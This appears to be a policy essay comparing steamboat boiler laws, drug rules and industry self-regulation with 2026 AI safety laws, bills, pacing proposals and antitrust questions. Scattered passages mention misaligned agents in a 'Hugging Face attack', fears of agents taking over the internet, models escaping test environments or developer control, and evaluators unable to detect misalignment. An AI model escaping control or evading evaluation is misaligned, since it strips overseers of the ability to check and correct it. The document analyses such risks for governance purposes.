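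Steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries lost money while they waited, so crews kept the boilers hot at every stop to avoid the delay of raising steam again. But the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. As the water level dropped, the fire weakened the exposed metal, and the boiler could burst. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. They consider racing between captains, which people also blamed, a debatable cause. The routine practice of keeping boilers hot to save a few minutes at the dock may have killed more people than the famous races did.

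Congress considered a bill in 1824 after an explosion in New York harbor killed 13 people, but did not pass it. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati just after taking on passengers. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, while Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that more than 300 passengers were on board and 117 survived. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year.

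The 1838 law required an inspection twice a year but did not say what inspectors should look for. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay was $5 from the owner for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure.

The 1852 law made the government pay for inspections, through a new Steamboat Inspection Service. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the boiler's working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and could order changes at any time. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case to keep the crew from tampering with it. Officials could not issue papers to a passenger steamboat that did not comply.

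Langlois and colleagues estimate explosions, deaths and travel on the western rivers for each year. Multiplying their rates by the miles that passengers and crew traveled gives these totals for the eight years before and after each law:

| | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the weak law | 63 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–46, after it | 67 | 502 | 71 |
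| 1845–52, before the strong law | 103 | 1,191 | 99 |
| 1853–60, after it | 47 | 578 | 28 |

Deaths halved after 1852, although people traveled 72 percent more. But the death rate fell by 71 percent after the weak first law and by 72 percent after the strong second one, so the laws look about equally effective in a simple before-and-after comparison. Explosions are a steadier measure, because the number of deaths depends heavily on whether a crowded boat blows up. The explosion rate fell by 55 percent after the first law and by 74 percent after the second.

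Steamboats were becoming safer throughout this period, even apart from the laws. After accounting for that trend, the age of the boats and crowding, Langlois and colleagues detected no effect from the 1838 law but a large one from the 1852 law. If the earlier pattern had continued, there would have been about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, instead of the actual 47. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860, so the benefit shrank over time.

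Other improvements arrived at about the same time. Shortly before 1852, many boats adopted a separate pump that kept water flowing at the dock, along with glass water gauges and stronger boiler heads. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode. Langlois and colleagues found no comparable drop when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the turning point, which suggests the law was the cause. But equipment that spread gradually could have produced a delayed drop. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation. I think the 1852 law prevented some explosions, but fewer than the raw figures would indicate.

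Boat owners themselves pushed for engineers' licenses. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma. An owner who hired a qualified engineer paid more than a rival who hired a man with three months' training, and licensing stopped all owners from saving money this way. The owners also got Congress to drop the clause in the 1838 law that treated any explosion as evidence of negligence.

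Inspection also caused problems. In *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) describes a controversial safety device that the Treasury Department introduced under the 1852 act, and considers it a failure. Requiring a boiler to survive a pressure test, rather than requiring a particular device, leaves engineers free to find a better design.

### What AI laws require now

California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest AI developers, and the European Union regulates any company that offers a general-purpose AI model there. The table covers the duties most relevant to a race.

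| | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 calculations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | State officials receive reports; no routine inspection | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
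| **New York, RAISE Act** | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosure, plus a yearly independent audit | Private auditors | Civil penalties | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
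| **EU AI Act** | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest above 10^25 calculations | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay other parts of the law. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery will apply from August 2028. These delays do not change the duties of frontier developers in the table, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance. The EU published guidelines on transparency only five days before enforcement began on August 2 (The Framework Podcast, 2026).

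The American state laws mostly require disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Publication helps companies in an assurance game, where each would be careful if it could trust its rivals to be careful too. California can also fine a company that breaks its own published framework. But the company writes that framework and may change it if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both began rewriting theirs in 2026.

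The fines are tiny for a leading company. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to Fortune, or $137 million a day. A $1 million fine equals about ten and a half minutes of that revenue. If breaking a rule brought OpenAI one extra day's revenue and the state caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $274 million to make violations unprofitable on average. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue, which is large enough to matter.

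The comparison is a little unfair to the states, because a company can commit several violations, and a public finding that it lied about safety could drive away customers. But these laws mostly punish companies for hiding or misreporting what they do, so a company that openly adopts a weak framework and follows it can go as fast as it likes.

Unlike the other states, Illinois requires audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the requirement as the first of its kind. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it reported doing, which nobody could learn from the framework alone. But the auditor cannot make the framework stricter.

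### Large companies, small companies and the threshold

Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose audits, reports and the staff to prepare them cost $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. A rule that applied to every company could therefore protect the leaders from new competitors, even if nobody intended it to.

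Revenue thresholds avoid most of this problem, but a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could build a dangerous model while staying below the limit. California partly closes this gap by requiring some reporting from smaller developers of frontier models. Congress could take the same approach. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main federal bills, set duties that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

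Small companies also worry about rules that don't formally apply to them. In August 2026, the White House agreed with leading AI companies on a voluntary process for reviewing new models, which appeared to exclude models that anyone can download. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported fears that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies. The government had not published the criteria, so smaller developers could not find out how to qualify. Publishing the criteria and letting any developer apply would remove much of that disadvantage without weakening the review.

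### Powers to stop a model

The power to block unsafe models changes a company's incentives more than a small fine does, because finishing a model early earns the company nothing if officials block it. The EU's AI Office can already order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk in Europe.

No American law gives federal officials a comparable power designed for AI. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, along with mandatory independent audits. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that transparency would keep falling short without such standards. By early December, three main bills would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compared them:

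| | Who tests the models | What the government could do | Limits on the speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, revised** | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards | None |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent organizations | Refuse the license a model needs for release | None |
| **SAFE AI Act, draft** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards and block models that fail | Officials could cap the growth of capabilities or of the resources that go into them |

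Representative Lori Trahan wrote the revised FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act, the only bipartisan bill of the three, comes from two Democrats and a Republican. Its sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

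A narrower bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical means to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The bill would help after something went wrong, but it would do little about the race beforehand.

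None of the three main bills overrides stronger state laws, but an earlier draft from June, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would have replaced them with national duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, also mentions civil penalties and court orders against companies that failed to comply.

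The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed must start again in the next one. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would add to the wait.

Among these bills, only the SAFE AI Act could impose a common rule on speed. It would let officials require human researchers to remain involved in AI development, for example, which Hashim and colleagues say would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. But the bill wouldn't require officials to set such limits, so a company planning its next model would have to guess whether they would.

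The power to block a model's release also depends on having people who can judge the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed system of pre-release checks would be only as effective as CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, has the capacity to make it. An understaffed agency would have to delay safe models or approve models it had barely examined. The institute notes that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors.

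### Amodei's plan and the waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his own outline for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, summarizes the five parts of the plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

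1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
2. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
4. Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
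5. Companies could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up.

The fourth part addresses the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. A better model helps researchers build an even better one, which helps them more. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would give evaluators time to find problems before the new model is used to build its successor.

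If the next model takes six months to build, a 90-day wait means the new model can help build it for only about half that time. Researchers would use the older model until then, so the wait would delay the project by less than 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. That leaves the new model available for 92 percent of the six months. Safety researchers at Anthropic can use the new model immediately.

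A waiting period slows a race but doesn't level it. Suppose Company A finishes a model on March 1, Company B finishes an equally good one on April 1, and both must wait 75 days. A can start using its model for research on May 15 and B on June 15. A is still a month ahead, so both companies have as much reason as before to finish training first. The wait does give safety work more time, and it makes a lead grow more slowly by delaying when one model can help build the next.

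The fifth part, the threshold, would do more to level the race. A company that reached a new level of capability without adequate safeguards would have to stop there, so it would gain nothing by neglecting safety to arrive sooner. Companies might then compete to finish their safeguards first. This works only if someone can measure both capability and safety well enough to enforce the threshold. Because a waiting period is much easier to enforce, it is a reasonable first step, though a poor substitute for the threshold.

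Enforcing the wait would also be difficult. A company could use a forbidden model in secret, or claim that a model was not "significantly" more capable. The embedded evaluators in the third part of the plan could check records of what the model had done. They would find it harder to judge research that served both safety and capability, and regulators would face the same problem with a required safety budget.

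### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published in October, gives the charge some support. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.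 Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

The steamboat laws suggest a problem with this draft. Inspectors under the 1838 law also received their $5 fee from the people they inspected. The fee did not formally depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Random assignment by the government, or payment from a common fund, would weaken that incentive.

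The other problem with Anthropic's draft is the word "imminent". A boiler inspector in 1853 only had to show that a boiler had failed a pressure test, not that it was about to explode. An AI evaluator who finds that a model sometimes escapes its test environment may be unable to say when, or whether, the model will cause a disaster. Under the draft, that uncertainty would count in favor of release.

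Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes at length Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who answered that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

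Amodei's November plan is much stricter. It includes a power to block internal training and leaves states free to go further in most areas. He also argues that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted only light rules would have little reason to propose this plan. But an essay commits a company to less than a bill's text does, so Anthropic's revised draft will be better evidence of what it is willing to accept.

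A rule that industry supports can still be good. Steamboat owners wanted engineers to be licensed, and explosions declined after licensing began. The owners also persuaded Congress to weaken the rule on negligence. Lawmakers can accept a company's good ideas and reject its self-serving ones, as long as someone without a stake in the company reads the proposed text closely.

### The cost of delay

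Checks before release keep good products off the market along with bad ones. The best-known study of this drawback is about the drug industry, the earlier example of a field where regulation may have stopped companies from competing by cutting safety.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Previously, companies had to show only that a drug was safe, and an application took effect automatically unless officials objected in time. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs introduced with a new active ingredient fell from about 41 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. His model, based on earlier demand for drugs, predicted no such fall. He also found little sign that the law had reduced spending on ineffective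 drugs. He concluded that the law hurt patients overall, by about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

Later research suggested that the 1962 law caused only part of the decline in new drugs, which had begun several years earlier. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects every cause except the American law, the law roughly halved the productivity of research, a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

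Peltzman probably also underestimated the benefits. He judged whether drugs worked partly from their sales, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing those that didn't. But doctors can mistakenly prescribe an ineffective drug for years. When the Food and Drug Administration reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962, it found 1,051 of them ineffective, nearly a third.

For AI, how much a delay hurts customers depends on what the rule delays. A licensing system delays the product, so customers can't use it until testing ends. Amodei's waiting period would let customers use the new model during that period, and they would be worse off only later, when its successor arrived late.

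As a rough calculation, suppose a new model would bring society $1 billion in benefits a day and a rule delays it by 75 days, at a cost of $75 billion. If the disaster the rule is meant to prevent would cost $10 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.75 percentage points. The same delay would be a waste for an ordinary update that poses almost no danger. This favors strict checks on the few models that go well beyond earlier ones and light checks on the rest.

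### The six questions

The table applies the earlier questions about leveling factors to the steamboat law, the rules now in force, and the two strongest proposals for slowing AI development.

| | Steamboat law of 1852 | State AI laws | EU AI Act | SAFE AI Act | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes the payoff?** | Yes: no papers, no passengers | Barely | Yes, if officials use their powers | Yes, if officials use their powers | Slightly |
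| **Covers every competitor that matters?** | Passenger boats only | The largest developers | Companies offering models in Europe | American frontier developers | American frontier developers |
| **Makes compliance visible?** | Pressure tests and licenses | Published documents; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Mostly to officials | Evaluators inside companies | Only with evaluators inside |
| **Acts in time?** | After decades of explosions | Already, in California | Fines only since August 2026 | Mostly 18 months after passage | Quick to set up once a law passes |
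| **Stays independent?** | Government paid for inspections | Companies write their own frameworks | Public agency | Government evaluators | Depends on who checks |
| **Costs less than it saves?** | Probably | Probably, but it saves little | Unclear | Depends on the limits set | Probably, for the most capable models |

The steamboat law did best on the first question, and it relied on a test an inspector could do in an afternoon. No comparable test exists for AI. METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk from misaligned models if one existed. An inspector who can stop a model but has no reliable test must risk either approving a dangerous model or blocking a safe one, and a company with a finished model will press for approval.

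Congress faced a similar problem in 1830, when even engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. It paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to blow up test boilers in a quarry, and the results disproved several popular theories. Few copies of the institute's report were printed, however, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The government could fund tests of AI models before any of the three bills passes, and publish the results more widely than the boiler report.

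## Voluntary pledges and professional norms

Competitors can adopt norms without waiting for Congress. A norm is a rule that people follow because others in their group expect them to. Norms can change the payoffs in a race because a company that breaks one may lose customers, recruits or the respect of its peers.

In the two-firm example, suppose a firm that goes fast while its rival is careful loses 3 points of reputation. Its payoff falls from 5 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. But if both firms go fast, the loss may disappear because neither stands out. A norm that relies on reputation therefore also depends on firms trusting each other, and it can collapse once a few competitors break it.

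Exclusion is a stronger penalty. A journal can reject papers from people who break the rules, and a funder can withdraw their grants, no matter how many others break the rules too. Like a large enough fine, exclusion can make being careful the better choice whatever a rival does.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments they considered most dangerous, such as inserting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. Nobody could enforce this request, but no scientist is known to have defied it.

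In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to end the pause and recommended precautions that increased with the danger, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health, a major funder of American biology, issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost some of his federal funding.

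The pause succeeded under favorable conditions. It lasted only seven months and did not restrict most biological research. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and those that could often depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen, another Stanford scientist, shared his ring of bacterial DNA only with people who promised not to use it for certain dangerous experiments. Researchers had careers at stake but no products to sell, and an accident would probably have infected laboratory workers first. The later guidelines were voluntary for companies that took no federal money.

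### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to enforce a norm without a funder's backing. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

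The industry's main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The program had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but the codes did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, with no outside check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program but had never done so.

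King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The data included 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry. Without this adjustment, a company might have looked dirty just because it was large or made a product that always causes pollution.

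Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began and improved more slowly afterward. The difference in improvement was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That comparison can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that membership slowed improvement, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

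The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the decade. Improvement across the industry sped up after 1990, but members kept improving at roughly the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Membership may also have acted as a "smoke screen" that made clean and dirty members look alike and protected the dirty ones from pressure. Or members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start than they were.

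Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company is then tempted to leave the effort to others, the same problem self-regulation was supposed to solve.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also set standards. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of punishment may not have been the only reason its norms worked better.

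Responsible Care later became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative who said Responsible Care had added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the program. Their results therefore apply to the program's early years, when it had no effective sanctions.

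### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that companies are supposed to set up:

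1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

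The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalty for breaking it and no limit on how fast a company may develop AI.

Supporters of the accord argue that the industry can police itself. Basu reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said safety "is how trust is earned." The accord also needed no vote in Congress. A chief executive may be embarrassed to break a signed public promise, and executives may find a board committee harder to ignore than an email from a worried employee.

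Safety advocates answer that a moral obligation is not enforceable, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that several of the practices were not new to the companies. Amodei signed for Anthropic but called the accord only "a start." In Gan's model, the accord could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

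The outside auditor improves on the early version of Responsible Care, whose members assessed themselves. But the accord does not require companies to publish what their auditors find. If a company's board is alone in learning that its controls have failed, customers and competitors cannot react, and the company's reputation does not suffer.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, two months before the accord, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers wanted the world to have the option to slow down, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

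Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier company to explicitly call for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

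The open letter of March 2023 asked companies to stop for six months, and none did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that no company could be confident that the others would follow. The 2026 statement asked for less, but it gave companies some evidence that senior people at their rivals would welcome a joint slowdown. If the companies are in an assurance game, this evidence could make each more willing to take part.

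This evidence is limited, because signing required little sacrifice and bound nobody. About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed on the first day, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. A person could also sincerely want a joint slowdown and still want their own company to race until one began, as players in a prisoner's dilemma do.

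Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the statement understated the danger. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety as much as experts disagree about the safety of AI. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought it helped attract more signatures. Because the wording is vague, the signers may disagree about when companies should slow down and by how much.

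### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay set out a more specific plan. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers by studying them, but that by 2026 an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the dangers.

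His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

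Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, letting outsiders watch its work, and Amodei wants governments to require the same of its competitors. It did not promise to slow down by any particular amount, because the other two steps depend on agreement with others.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could help competitors trust each other's promises. If a company promises to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research, its rivals can't inspect its computers to check. An evaluator working at the company could question employees, compare the company's account with its records, and announce only whether the company had kept its promise.

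In the fast-moving version of Fudenberg and Koh's example, joint pacing breaks down if cheating can stay hidden for more than about six months. A monthly report from a reliable evaluator would be well within that limit.

The evaluators also need to be independent enough to report bad news. If the company can dismiss them or veto what they publish, their silence is poor evidence that it is keeping its promises. If only Anthropic has evaluators, its competitors learn about Anthropic, but it learns nothing about them.

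### Testing the race to the top

Amodei presents his plan as part of a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Dubach summarizes the idea in *Two Anthropics* as rivals seeing a leading company's safety practices work and copying them, until the whole industry changes.

In the two-firm example, the race to the top works if being careful attracts enough customers. Suppose that when one firm is careful and the other is fast, some customers switch to the careful firm, moving *b* points to it from the fast firm. The careful firm then gets *b* and the fast one gets 5 − *b*. If *b* is more than 2, each firm does better by being careful whatever the other does.

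If *b* is 1.5, a firm facing a fast rival does better by being careful (1.5 rather than 1), but a firm facing a careful rival does better by being fast (3.5 rather than 3). One firm therefore serves customers who care about safety while the other rushes. A careful company can succeed commercially without changing its competitors' behavior.

AI companies copy each other's safety practices to some extent. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such frameworks, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul that month. The sequence alone doesn't show whether the companies were responding to customers, governments or their own researchers. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly because of its competitors, which is the opposite of what the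 race-to-the-top theory predicts.

Sales records would provide better evidence, because they might show customers choosing a company for a particular safety practice and a rival adopting that practice after losing their business. If customers were the cause, rivals should also adopt it sooner in products for buyers who ask about safety, such as banks and hospitals, than in products for other buyers. A practice that delays a release would be more convincing than a new policy document, because rivals would have to delay their own releases to copy it.

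Embedded evaluators offer a chance to test the idea of a race to the top. If OpenAI and Google admitted evaluators with similar access before any law required it, and could point to customers who had asked for them, that would be some evidence for the idea. If they acted only after an accident or under government pressure, the evidence would be much weaker. The accord complicates the test because both companies have already promised to use outside auditors.

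Even a successful race to the top would favor precautions that customers want for themselves, such as keeping a bank's records private, over those that protect outsiders.

### Antitrust law and joint slowdowns

Companies that agreed to slow down together, as in Amodei's second step, could violate US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason" to agreements between competitors, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But when competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering any justification. A joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would stop developing and releasing products.

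This suspicion is reasonable, because companies that all stopped work on new models could save a great deal on research while still charging customers for the old ones. An outsider might find it hard to tell a pause for safety from a cartel.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a defense. Felstead cites a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the transaction.

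The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. They would resume once they had dealt with the danger. The table compares four versions of the scheme. It includes Felstead's view of the first three and, in the last row, his view of a legal mandate.

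| Version | What companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | They promise each other to pause under set conditions | High, because a court might condemn it without hearing the safety argument |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a contract with the same auditor, and all pause if one company's model fails | More defensible, but one company's failure still restricts the others |
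| Legal requirement | They run the tests and pause because the law says they must | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating make a pause reliable, but they also create legal trouble because they help to prove that competitors made an agreement. King and Lenox describe a similar problem in the chemical industry, where antitrust rules were part of the reason the trade association had little power to punish its members.

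In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) of illegally coordinating a slowdown. The suit claims that this could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation doesn't prove there was an agreement, but even a weak case can make companies cautious, because antitrust plaintiffs can win three times their damages and state attorneys general can sue when federal officials don't.

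AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the proposed exemption a ruse and suggest another way to organize safety talks.

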